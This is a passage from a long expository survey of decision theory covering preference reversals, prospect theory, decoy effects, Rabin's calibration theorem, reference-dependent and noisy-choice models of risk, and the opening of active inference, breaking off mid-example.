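But she chose S over R, so her preferences form a loop, and no set of numbers can represent them. This argument doesn't use probabilities or averages, so replacing expected utility with Buchak's rule doesn't help.

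One student in the experiment with real money agreed to a cycle of losing trades in an interview, which Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed. He had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 three times. Yet he valued the safer bet at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. Lichtenstein asked whether he would pay 550 for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 401. He agreed to each step and saw immediately that he had lost 149 points. He still said that he would be happier playing the safer bet, and that 399 points was too little for the riskier one.

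He defended his price of 550 as about a third of 1,600. He ignored the 25 in 36 chance of losing 150 points, which brings the bet's average payout down to about 385. His reasoning fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

These reversals could still be consistent with a single ranking. In these experiments, a random counteroffer determined whether a student sold the bet or played it. For somebody who violates independence, the best price to state under that procedure may differ from the sum she finds equally good. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this explanation by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum between the two bets' prices. A person who prices the riskier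 bet at $6 but chooses a certain $5 over it has overpriced it. Overpricing of the riskier bet alone accounted for about two thirds of the reversals, while only a tenth involved choices that formed a loop among themselves. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a failure of *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should give the same answer.

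### Gains and losses instead of final wealth

People can also make conflicting choices when only the description changes. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between a certain 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled.

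Both groups faced the same final outcomes. They could end up 1,500 richer for certain, or have an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. A utility function like Bernoulli's, which depends only on final wealth, must rank the two options the same way in both problems.

In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, here their wealth after the initial gift. In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of a typical participant's gain or loss as

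v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

A loss therefore counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. The exponent of 0.88 means that a second 500 gained or lost counts for less than the first.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 estimates for gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.06 and a 99% chance about 0.91. The extra weight on small chances helps explain why people buy lottery tickets, and the drop in weight from certainty to a 99% chance helps explain Allais's results. An even chance gets a weight of about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses.

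These numbers reproduce both majorities.

| | Certain amount | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| After receiving 1,000 | 237 | 0.42 × 437 = 184 |
| After receiving 2,000 | −534 | 0.45 × (−982) = −442 |

The certain amount scores higher in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Each gain or loss still has a single number, but the number for any level of *wealth* depends on the reference point. The experimenters set that point by mentioning a gift. Outside the laboratory, a forecaster has to guess whether a worker who expected a $2,000 bonus and received $1,500 will treat the $1,500 as a gain or the shortfall as a loss. Some later theories derive the reference point from what people expect.

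In a replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) found that framing effects remain when experimenters describe all the options equally fully. This is evidence against the explanation that some framing effects arise because one option has a vaguer description than the other, such as "200 people will be saved", which does not mention what happens to everybody else.

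### The pen that almost nobody wanted

The other options available can also change what people choose. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group of people a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose another pen, which was clearly less attractive. Only 2% chose it, but the share who took the Cross pen rose to 46%.

The unattractive pen is a decoy. It is worse than the Cross pen but not obviously worse than the money, so it gives people a reason to choose the Cross pen. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first demonstrated this effect in 1982. The effect contradicts random utility models, in which adding an option can never increase an existing option's share.

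The pen result is weak evidence by itself, because a gap of 10 points could easily arise by chance with about a hundred people in each group. In another of Simonson and Tversky's tests, a decoy raised the share choosing a Panasonic microwave from 43% to 60%. However, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect is mostly limited to products described entirely by numbers. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room's quality from a photograph. The decoy effect is therefore a problem for random utility models, but a less general one than preference reversals.

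### Do people build their preferences or look them up?

Slovic concluded from findings like these that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, using whatever method suits the question. On this view, the student in the interview got one answer from his method of setting prices and another from his method of choosing, and had no hidden true value for the riskier bet. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take the related position in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values.

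The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but measure them badly. Plott defended a version of this view in 1996, arguing that people discover what they want through practice if they have incentives and feedback. A first answer to an unfamiliar question may be poor evidence of what a person wants, just as a beginner's first throw is poor evidence of where she was aiming.

Both views predict that prices and choices will disagree at first, so the reversals alone can't decide between them. They differ on whether the disagreement can be corrected. If stable preferences exist, a researcher should be able to estimate a person's pricing bias from some bets, subtract it, and predict her choices among other bets. Her answers to different ways of asking should also converge as she gains experience. If people construct their preferences, the values they settle on may depend on where they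 started or which procedure they practised.

Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings. According to Collins and James (2015), this experience made reversals less common. But Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that participants in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the last market price, even though that price was no evidence of what the item was worth to them. When bids converge for this reason, the convergence doesn't show that people have learned their own preferences.

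Arbitrary starting numbers also seem to affect how much people will pay. In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would pay that many dollars for a product. They then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet each fifth offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, so the ranking of the two products was stable even though the amounts were not. Later experiments by other researchers found much weaker effects, so the size of the gap is in doubt.

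The large 2026 experiment on Allais's effects provides evidence for stable preferences. McGranaghan and colleagues measured the same valuations more than once so they could separate lasting differences between people from noise. They attributed about half of the variation to lasting differences. A person's valuations also strongly predicted her later choices, which would not happen if people invented each answer from nothing.

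The two views are therefore partly compatible. A person may have a firm preference for the keyboard but only a vague idea of what it is worth in dollars, so she has to construct the price but not the ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews are consistent with this. Of 11 students who had reversed their preferences, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning that they could lose money. The other two refused, saying that both answers expressed their true feelings.

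### Giving each context its own utility function

A defender of expected utility theory can write utility as u(x, c), where x is the outcome and c is the context. In a given context, the value of a lottery is

p₁u(x₁, c) + p₂u(x₂, c) + …

A person may then have one utility function for pricing and another for choosing. The loop disappears because she ranks R above S when pricing and S above R when choosing. Within each context she can still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem still applies. But she can still lose 149 points if somebody leads her from one context to the other.

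Letting utilities vary with context also makes choices much harder to predict. With ten outcomes, a fixed utility function has eight free numbers once we set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. With 20 contexts, there are 160, even if the best and worst outcomes never change. We then can't use answers from one context to predict choices in another unless we assume some connection between the two. At the extreme, we could treat every menu as a separate context and give a utility of 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to everything else. This would fit any set of choices, but we couldn't use it to predict what the person would pick from a new menu.

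The theory can make predictions again if we restrict how context can affect choices. Prospect theory does so by reducing context to a single number, the reference point, and using the same value function for every reference point. Another approach is to assume that a population contains a few types of people with fixed attitudes to risk, and that context changes only how common each type is. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, researchers can recover such a model from how people's choices respond to price changes.

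Some context effects are harder to accommodate. *Pure Risk* (2026) notes that people's attitudes to risk in one insurance market only partly match their attitudes in another, and describes a way to separate such attitudes from the value of the outcomes. Suppose a traveller finds three holidays as good as $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and is indifferent between a certain $2,000 and a coin flip between $1,000 and $3,000. Expected utility theory then implies that she is also indifferent between the middle holiday and a coin flip between the other two. If she strictly prefers the middle holiday, we can't explain this by adjusting its utility, because her comparisons with money have already determined it. We could give her a separate utility function for holidays, but the numbers for holidays and money would no longer share a scale, even though she can easily compare the two.

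### Testing one restricted version

Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, treat the context as a feature of the gamble itself. They assume that each person finds any prize at or below some threshold disappointing. The total probability of a disappointing prize determines which utility function she uses to calculate expected utility. In the simplest version she has only two functions, one for gambles in which disappointment is unlikely and one for the rest.

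For example, suppose prizes of $30 or less disappoint her, and she changes functions when their probability exceeds 30%. One of Honda and Sun's examples uses the following utilities.

| | $20 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment unlikely | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Disappointment likely | 4 | not needed | 12 |

A certain $50 is worth 10. An even chance of $100 or $20 is worth only 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, because disappointment is likely. But a gamble with a 60% chance of $50, a 20% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $20 is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6. She prefers this mixture to either of the options it combines, as many people did in the experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues.

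If several gambles carry the same probability of disappointment, mixing them leaves that probability unchanged, so under the model her choices must obey independence. A violation of independence without a change in that probability would refute the model.

To test for changing attitudes, Honda and Sun used pairs of gambles that share a worst prize w. In their introductory example, both gambles pay w with a probability of 90%. One pays $150 otherwise, while the other is equally likely to pay $100 or $200. The person prefers the second gamble if

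0.9u(w) + 0.05u(100) + 0.05u(200) > 0.9u(w) + 0.1u(150)

The term 0.9u(w) cancels, so raising w from $0 to $90 should not change her choice. It cancels under Buchak's rule as well, because the probabilities and the order of the prizes stay the same.

The experiment used smaller prizes and raised w in ten steps from $0 to about $4. Participants marked the row, if any, at which they would switch from one gamble to the other. Of the 217 participants, 120 (55%) switched, although expected utility theory predicts that nobody would.

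A prediction of zero switches is easy to contradict, though. The two gambles had equal average payouts in every row, so some participants may have been nearly indifferent and placed the line casually. The switches also split almost evenly, 63 one way and 57 the other, as we would expect if many of them were arbitrary.

Later stages of the experiment provide better evidence. When Honda and Sun varied the probability of the worst prize instead of its size, 84% of participants who had switched earlier also switched this time, compared with 41% of those who had not. They also used each participant's switching points to estimate her thresholds, then gave her new pairs of questions like Allais's. In the common ratio questions, 35% of participants reversed their preference when the two choices lay on opposite sides of an estimated threshold, and only 4% did when both lay on the same side. For the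 common consequence questions, the figures were 19% and 8%. We would not expect these differences if participants had switched arbitrarily. But crossing a threshold may also have meant a larger change in the probability of winning nothing, which matters in other theories too.

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether context improves predictions in general. They trained neural networks to predict people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. A network that evaluated both gambles together predicted better than one that valued each gamble separately, as expected utility and prospect theory do. A simpler model, which mixed two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities depending on the pair offered, came close to the best network, so limited dependence on context was enough to capture most of the improvement.

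More recently, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff used large language models to extract people's reasons for risky choices from their written explanations. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026) concludes that such reports challenge the assumption, common in standard models, that people decide for the same reason in every context. People may invent reasons after the fact, so this evidence is most useful when the stated reasons also predict new choices.

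## From 2000: small gambles that a utility of wealth cannot explain

Bernoulli explained caution with a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that such a curve cannot plausibly explain why people turn down modest bets.

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, even though the bet is worth $5 on average. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, only people with less than $1,100 would refuse it, and somebody with $20,000 should value it at $4.72. A utility curve that bends more sharply can explain the refusal, but the same curve then has to apply to larger bets.

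### What the refusal implies

Assume that her utility function u is concave and that she refuses the bet at every level of wealth w. Refusing means that the gain would add no more utility than the loss would take away:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Write u′(w) for her marginal utility, the value of one more dollar at wealth w. It never rises as she gets richer, so each of the 110 dollars she might gain is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore 110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100), or

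u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100)

These two levels of wealth are $210 apart. Each time her wealth rises by $210, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. After 100 such steps, when she is only $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 of what it was at the start.

Marginal utility that shrinks this fast adds up to a finite total, which limits the utility any gain can bring her. We can find a tight limit by adding up utility in blocks of dollars. Let L be the utility of the last $100 she owns now, u(w) − u(w − 100).

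Because she refuses the bet, the next $110 would be worth at most L. If she had that money, her last $100 would be worth at most 10/11 of L, since they would be the least valuable 100 of those 110 dollars. She would still refuse the bet, so the following $110 would also be worth at most 10/11 of L, and so on. Any gain, however large, is worth at most

L × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11L

Losses compound in the other direction. The last $110 she owns are worth at least 1.1L. If she lost them, she would still refuse the bet, so the next $100 down must be worth at least 1.1L and the next $110 at least 1.21L. A loss of $1,000 includes nine of these blocks, so it costs her at least

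L × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) ≈ 14.9L

Since 14.9L is more than 11L, she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a trillion dollars.

Hardly anybody would refuse that bet. But anyone who accepts it must have a utility curve that is almost straight over a range of $210, and would therefore take the small bet too. If utility depends only on final wealth, curvature is the only source of risk aversion in expected utility theory, so the theory can't explain why people turn down small bets in everyday life. Rich people's refusals are especially hard to explain this way. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In the survey, 71% turned down a hypothetical bet with an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550.

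### Does she have to refuse at every level of wealth?

The theorem still works if the person might accept the bet once she was rich enough, which answers the objection that its premise is too strong. The blog post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* describes Neville, who refuses an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $55 whenever he has less than $20,000. With $15,000, he must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000. Mu and colleagues note that somebody who refuses Rabin's bet whenever she has less than $300,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million when she has less than $290,000.

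A refusal at a single level of wealth does not imply this, because her utility curve might have a kink at exactly $20,000, her current wealth. But if she earned another $500 and still refused, the kink would have to move to $20,500. A kink that moves with a person's wealth is a reference point, which a fixed utility of wealth does not have.

Some readers of the post about Neville defended the theory as a guide to good decisions. One argued that Neville would change his mind if somebody described the bet as an even chance of ending up with $14,950 or $15,055. Others suggested that he might suspect a rigged coin, or decide the bet wasn't worth the trouble. These points fairly explain some refusals, and they don't count against the theory as advice. On this view, Rabin's theorem shows that people who can afford small favourable bets should take them.

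### Utility of wealth or utility of income

The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj gave a more basic reply, which Schechter (2006) summarises in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise*. They argued that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income.

If outcomes are amounts won or lost, a person who refuses the bet at every level of wealth satisfies the same inequality each time:

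½u(+110) + ½u(−100) ≤ u(0)

The proof chains together a different inequality from each level of wealth. If she values gains and losses instead of total wealth, her refusal gives the same inequality at every level, so the chain can't be built. Suppose she counts gains at face value and losses double. Rabin's bet is then worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45, so she refuses it. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,100, which is worth ½ × 2,100 − ½ × 2,000 = 50.

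Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth, so Rabin's theorem counts against a utility of final wealth, not against averaging utilities. But a utility of income is itself reference dependent. Like prospect theory, it drops the assumption that each level of wealth has a single utility, though it still averages utilities in the ordinary way.

Counting every loss double makes her refuse Rabin's bet at any scale, including an even chance of losing $100,000 or gaining $110,000. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) avoids this with a penalty on losses that shrinks as the stakes grow. In its example, a person with wealth of 1,000 refuses an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11, but accepts larger versions of the bet.

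### Other risks a person already faces

A theory that keeps utility of wealth but gives up averaging can explain why someone refuses Rabin's bet. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², a person with a straight utility curve values the bet at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −47.5 and refuses it. But Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to a broad range of alternatives to expected utility.

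Mu and colleagues went further by considering the risks that a person already faces, for example from investments or poor health. For any target level of final wealth, winning Rabin's bet lifts her over the target if she would otherwise have fallen short by up to $110, and losing drops her below it if she would otherwise have beaten it by less than $100. If her other risks spread her possible wealth widely and smoothly enough, her wealth without the bet is more likely to be within $110 below the target than within $100 above it. The bet then raises her chance of reaching every target, so anyone who prefers more money to less should accept it.

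The other risks need a standard deviation of only about $2,000 if they follow a logistic distribution, which is a common bell-shaped one. An investor with $100,000 in an American share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Expected utility, prospect theory and Buchak's rule all imply that this investor should take the bet if her wealth follows a distribution of this kind.

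These theories can explain a refusal only if she considers the bet separately from everything else she owns, which economists call narrow framing. Thoma and Weisberg raise a closely related objection to Buchak, that the risks in the rest of a person's life make Buchak's rule less cautious. How a person divides up her risks is a kind of context that no utility function of final wealth represents.

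### When the reference point is a distribution

If people judge gains and losses against a reference point, a theory has to say where that point is. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that it is whatever the person recently expected. A worker who expected a $2,000 bonus and received $1,500 would therefore feel a loss. People are often unsure what will happen, so the reference point can be a probability distribution.

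Suppose that P(w) is the probability of ending up with w and Q(r) is the probability that she had expected of ending up with r. For modest sums, where money itself has roughly constant value, the value of her prospects is

V = Σ Σ P(w) × Q(r) × [w + g(w − r)]

The sum runs over every pair of a possible result and an expected one. The first term inside the brackets is the money itself, and the second is the feeling of gain or loss. We can let g(x) be x for gains and 2x for losses. If she expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50, she feels a gain of $50 compared with $0 and a loss of $50 compared with $100, and the formula averages the two.

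In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin apply the model to insurance. A person has a 50% chance of having to pay $100, and can pay $55 to insure against it. Whether she buys the insurance depends on what she had expected.

| What she expected | Value of insuring | Value of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| To pay nothing | −165 | −150 |
| To pay $55 for insurance | −55 | −67.5 |
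| To take the risk | −87.5 | −75 |

In the first row, the risk comes as a surprise. Every payment is a loss and counts three times, once as money and twice as a feeling, so she compares the $55 premium with an average loss of $50 and declines the insurance. In the second row, she has got used to paying the premium, so it no longer feels like a loss, but paying $100 would feel like losing another $45, so she insures. In the third row, the premium is a loss compared with paying nothing and a gain compared with paying $100. Its value is −55 + ½ × (−110) + ½ × 45 = −87.5, and she takes the risk.

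The last two rows describe plans that she would carry out if she expected to. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium, and assume that she chooses the best one. Here the best plan is to insure, since −55 is better than −75. But if the premium were $70, she would back out of a plan to insure, because once she expected to pay, she would value paying at −70 and taking the risk at −45. She would still prefer to commit herself to insuring in advance, because −70 is better than −75.

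The value of paying $55 ranges from −165 to −55, even though the money and the odds stay the same. In this theory, beliefs therefore affect both the probabilities of the outcomes and their values. The reference distribution describes what she expected, which may differ from what she wants, so it is not a target distribution.

When a person commits herself well in advance, her choice sets both the outcome and the expectation, so the spread of the gamble itself affects its value. The value of −75 is the average payment, −50, minus half the average gap between two independent plays. This formula is exactly Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², although the two theories start from different ideas. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) generalise this result in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*. They prove that the committed version of the model, with straight-line gains and losses and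 a preference for more money over less, is exactly the overlap between rank-dependent utility and another generalisation of expected utility.

Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledged in 2007 that there was little evidence about where reference points come from. They cite a study of the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants decide whether to swap a suitcase containing an unknown prize for a guaranteed sum. After bad news about their suitcase, contestants turned down relatively better offers, as we would expect if they still compared offers with their earlier hopes. The model also has to assume narrow framing, in which a person considers a bet on its own, because someone who expected very large risks would be almost risk-neutral about an extra $100 bet.

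### Caution as a mistake about numbers

Khaw, Li and Woodford offer a different explanation, published in full in 2021. In their theory, a person who cares only about average payouts may still look risk-averse because she perceives sums of money imprecisely.

She chooses between a certain sum C and a chance p of winning a larger sum X. Her impression of each sum is its logarithm plus a random error with variance ν². From experience, she knows that the logarithms of the sums she meets vary with variance σ². Her best estimate of a sum is therefore a compromise between her impression and a typical sum, and the impression gets a weight of

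β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

This weight is less than 1 whenever there is any noise. It makes large sums look smaller than they are and small sums look larger, so X typically seems to be only (X/C)^β times as large as C. She takes the gamble half the time when p × (X/C)^β = 1, which means that

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

For an even chance and a β of 0.8, the ratio has to be 2.38, so she values an even chance of winning $23.80 the same as a certain $10, although the gamble pays $11.90 on average. The same ratio applies to $1,000 and $2,380, so her caution at small stakes does not lead to absurd refusals at large ones. Her choices also vary from one occasion to the next, as the choices of Mosteller and Nogee's players did.

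If this is why she refuses, the refusal is poor evidence of what she wants, and a clearer presentation of the sums might change it. In Kőszegi and Rabin's account, by contrast, the loss she fears is part of her welfare. But in this simple form the theory doesn't explain Rabin's bet. The $110 and the $100 are equally likely, so if she shrinks her estimates of both in the same way, the gain still looks larger more often than not. She would refuse regularly only if she also perceived losses differently from gains, or disliked them more.

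### Why noisy-choice models can rank people wrongly

Noise also affects how researchers measure risk aversion. They usually assume a utility function with one adjustable number, such as

u(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

where a higher *a* means more risk aversion. Bernoulli's logarithm is the case where *a* reaches 1. They then add random errors to expected utility, as in the logit model, and find the value of *a* that best fits a person's choices.

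José Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that this method has a serious flaw. Take a choice between a certain $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16, and suppose the difference between the two errors follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that a person with an *a* of 0.3 has a 62% chance of choosing the certain $10, compared with 52% for an *a* of 2 and 50.5% for an *a* of 3. The most risk-averse person chooses almost at random because her utility curve is so flat at these sums that the errors are usually much larger than the difference in expected utility between the options.

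Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that estimating each person's noise separately does not fix the problem. In their example, Anne has an *a* of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.5, while Bob has an *a* of 0.3 and an error variance of 1. The table shows how often each chooses the safe option.

| Choice | Anne | Bob | Anne, sums tripled | Bob, sums tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
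| $8, or an even chance of $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or an even chance of $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or an even chance of $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne chooses more cautiously than Bob at the original stakes, as she should. When the sums triple, Bob chooses more cautiously, although their utility functions and noise levels haven't changed. Multiplying all the sums by k multiplies Bob's utility differences by k^0.7 and Anne's by k^0.2, so his grow relative to hers by a factor of k^0.5. A large enough k therefore makes Bob the more cautious of the two, whatever their noise levels.

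Sung and Wincelberg's main theorem gives the exact condition under which this must happen. Suppose A is more risk-averse than B, and let u″(x) measure how sharply a utility curve bends at x. Some pair of options will produce a reversal, however much noise each person has, if and only if the ratio of B's u″(x) to A's u″(x) has no upper limit. The noise may differ from one pair of options to another, provided that similar pairs have similar noise. For the utility function above, the ratio grows in proportion to x^(a−b), where *a* and *b* are A's and B's coefficients, so reversals are unavoidable.

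This matters to anyone who measures a person's caution with a single number. If a researcher saw only the choices with tripled sums, the standard method would still rank Bob as more tolerant of risk, even though he took the safe option more often in every row. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner in which, as we would intuitively expect, more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two options with equal averages.

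To fix this, Apesteguia and Ballester put the randomness in *a* itself, which makes their model a version of Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility. This prevents reversals when one option is a more spread-out version of the other, but only because every risk-averse person in the model picks the safer option every time. Researchers usually have to add occasional mistakes to the model to fit real choices.

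Sung and Wincelberg instead keep the added errors and change the utility function. They fix one very cautious function and one less cautious function, and describe each person by the weight she gives to the very cautious one. With suitable noise levels, the more risk-averse of two people is then always more likely to choose the safer option.

*Distributional Approach to Risk Preferences* also describes a person's attitude to risk with a distribution. In existing laboratory data, this approach predicted new choices at least as well as standard methods that use a single estimate. It also measured how stable each person's attitude was, which a single estimate cannot do.

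### Learning a whole distribution or only its average

All these models assume that a person knows the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn them from experience, and what they learn may limit how they can choose. Suppose one chest always pays 2 coins, while another pays 0 or 4 with equal chances. If someone remembers only the average payouts, applying her utility function to them gives both chests the same score. If she remembers the distributions and her utility is the square root of the payout, the expected utility is 1.41 for the first chest and 1 for the second.

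*The Experience-Experience Gap* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2025) tested whether people who learn distributions choose differently. The researchers recruited 423 people online for an initial study and a replication. Participants watched sacks come out of treasure chests, and each sack contained a gain or loss of up to 7 coins. In one task, they saw 30 sacks from a single chest before moving to the next. In the other, sacks from four chests alternated, and participants chose between two sacks in each round. The second task made each chest's distribution much harder to learn, and participants' estimates were considerably less accurate.

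In the first task, participants favoured less variable chests more for gains than for losses, as prospect theory predicts. Their estimates of the average payouts did not explain this difference. In the second task, they showed the opposite pattern. Rosenberg and Eldar conclude that people need to learn a distribution before they can apply a utility function to its possible outcomes.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but limited. In the replication, participants' tendency to choose variable chests among losses fell to about a sixth of its earlier size and was no longer distinguishable from chance, according to the supplement to *Distributional Learning is Associated with Modified Risk Preferences*, a later version of the preprint. Ratings of how happy participants would be with a random sack replicated better. People whose learning differed more between the tasks tended to show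 a larger difference in preferences, but the correlation was only 0.11.

People could also form such preferences without learning a distribution, by converting each result into utility when they see it and remembering the average utility. A simple model of this kind fitted the data worse. But when Rosenberg and Eldar let the weight on extreme results differ between tasks, the simple model did almost as well as their own in the replication, scoring 4,824 against 4,820 on a measure where lower is better.

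The tasks also differed in that participants saw the result of every choice in the second task but of none in the first. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, note that earlier studies have generally found that such feedback changes how much risk people take, even when they know the exact odds. Giving the same feedback in both tasks could separate the effect of feedback from that of learning the distribution.

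## From 2009: preferences written as probability distributions over outcomes

In the theories described so far, probabilities describe what a person expects or how often she chooses something, while other numbers describe what she wants. Active inference uses probability distributions for both expectations and wants. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and two colleagues presented an early version in their 2009 paper *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* Decision theorists had already connected value with probability in two other ways, both of which still use averaging.

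### Two earlier links between value and probability

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which people value events, which are anything that might turn out to be true, such as "I have coffee this evening". The desirability of an event is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if the event happened. The coffee drinker gave a utility of 10 to coffee followed by sound sleep and 0 to coffee followed by a bad night. In the evening she thinks coffee has a 70% chance of keeping her awake, so its desirability is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that in this theory a person's utilities depend on both her beliefs and how much she values the things she ultimately cares about. The single number for coffee is already an average over a distribution, and it changes when her beliefs change.

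We can also write desirability as a ratio. Let P(A) be the probability of event A, and let M(A) be the sum of P(w)u(w) over every way w that A could come true. Then

V(A) = M(A)/P(A)

Suppose she has coffee on 10% of evenings. Coffee with sound sleep has a probability of 0.03 and coffee with a bad night has a probability of 0.07, so M is 0.03 × 10 + 0.07 × 0 = 0.3, and V is 0.3/0.1 = 3. P and M are both measures, which means that if two events can't both happen, each measure's value for "one or the other" is the sum of its values for the two events.

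The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences have this form under certain conditions. The central condition, which Bolker (1998) recalled in *The Logic of Decision*, is that if she prefers A to B, and the two events can't both happen, then she must rank "A or B" between them. She never has to consider Savage's impossible acts, because she compares only events and not every assignment of outcomes to states.

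A commenter on the forum post *probability is real and value is complex* further concluded that a person could have an expected value for everything without any underlying utility function. In a later post, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, abramdemski (2020) argued that people never finish imagining a possible world, since they can always add another detail. There may then be no complete outcomes for a utility function to apply to. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify what language describes the events or how desirabilities should change as a person learns. Even if abramdemski is right, each event still gets exactly one number.

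In 1996 Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi interpreted utility itself as a probability. Suppose a person needs money to repair her car, and the bill will be $50 with a probability of 70% and $100 otherwise. If she cares only about paying the bill, her utility for an amount of money is the probability that it will cover the bill. That probability is 0 with no money, 0.7 with $50 and 1 with $100. She prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing, because the coin flip gives her only a 50% chance of being able to pay. She looks risk-averse, although she is only maximising that chance.

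In general, let T be the unknown sum she needs and X the payout of a lottery that is independent of T. Then

P(X ≥ T) = p₁P(T ≤ x₁) + p₂P(T ≤ x₂) + …

This is the expected utility formula, with P(T ≤ x) in place of u(x). The distribution describes a bill she can't predict rather than how often she wants each sum, since she would take $100 over $50 every time.

### Matching a target

For each action, an active inference agent has a forecast q, which specifies how likely it thinks each outcome would be. It compares this forecast with its target distribution p, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

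D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The sum is over all outcomes, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the forecast and target match, and positive otherwise. Outcomes add the most to it when they are likely under the forecast but unlikely under the target.

The agent may also be unable to observe the state of the world directly. It then picks the action with the lowest expected free energy,

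G = D(q(s)‖p(s)) + Σ q(s)H(s)

where s is a state and H(s) is the entropy of the agent's observations in that state, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If observation o has probability P(o | s), then H(s) = −Σ P(o | s) log P(o | s).

Researchers call the divergence "risk" and the other term "ambiguity". Suppose a paraglider's altimeter always gives the correct height in clear air but is equally likely to show either of two heights in cloud. The ambiguity is 0 in clear air and log 2, or about 0.69, in cloud. If a route through clear air and a route through cloud matched her target equally well, she would choose clear air, where her altimeter is more informative.

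Active inference uses "risk" in an unusual sense. A guaranteed result, which an economist would call risk-free, can carry a great deal of risk for an agent whose target is spread over several outcomes.

### Apples and oranges

Suppose an agent's target is 75% apples and 25% oranges. It can observe which fruit it gets, so there is no ambiguity, and it can choose any probability q of getting an apple. It could use the target in two ways.

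One is to maximise the average log-probability of the fruit it gets:

q log 0.75 + (1 − q) log 0.25

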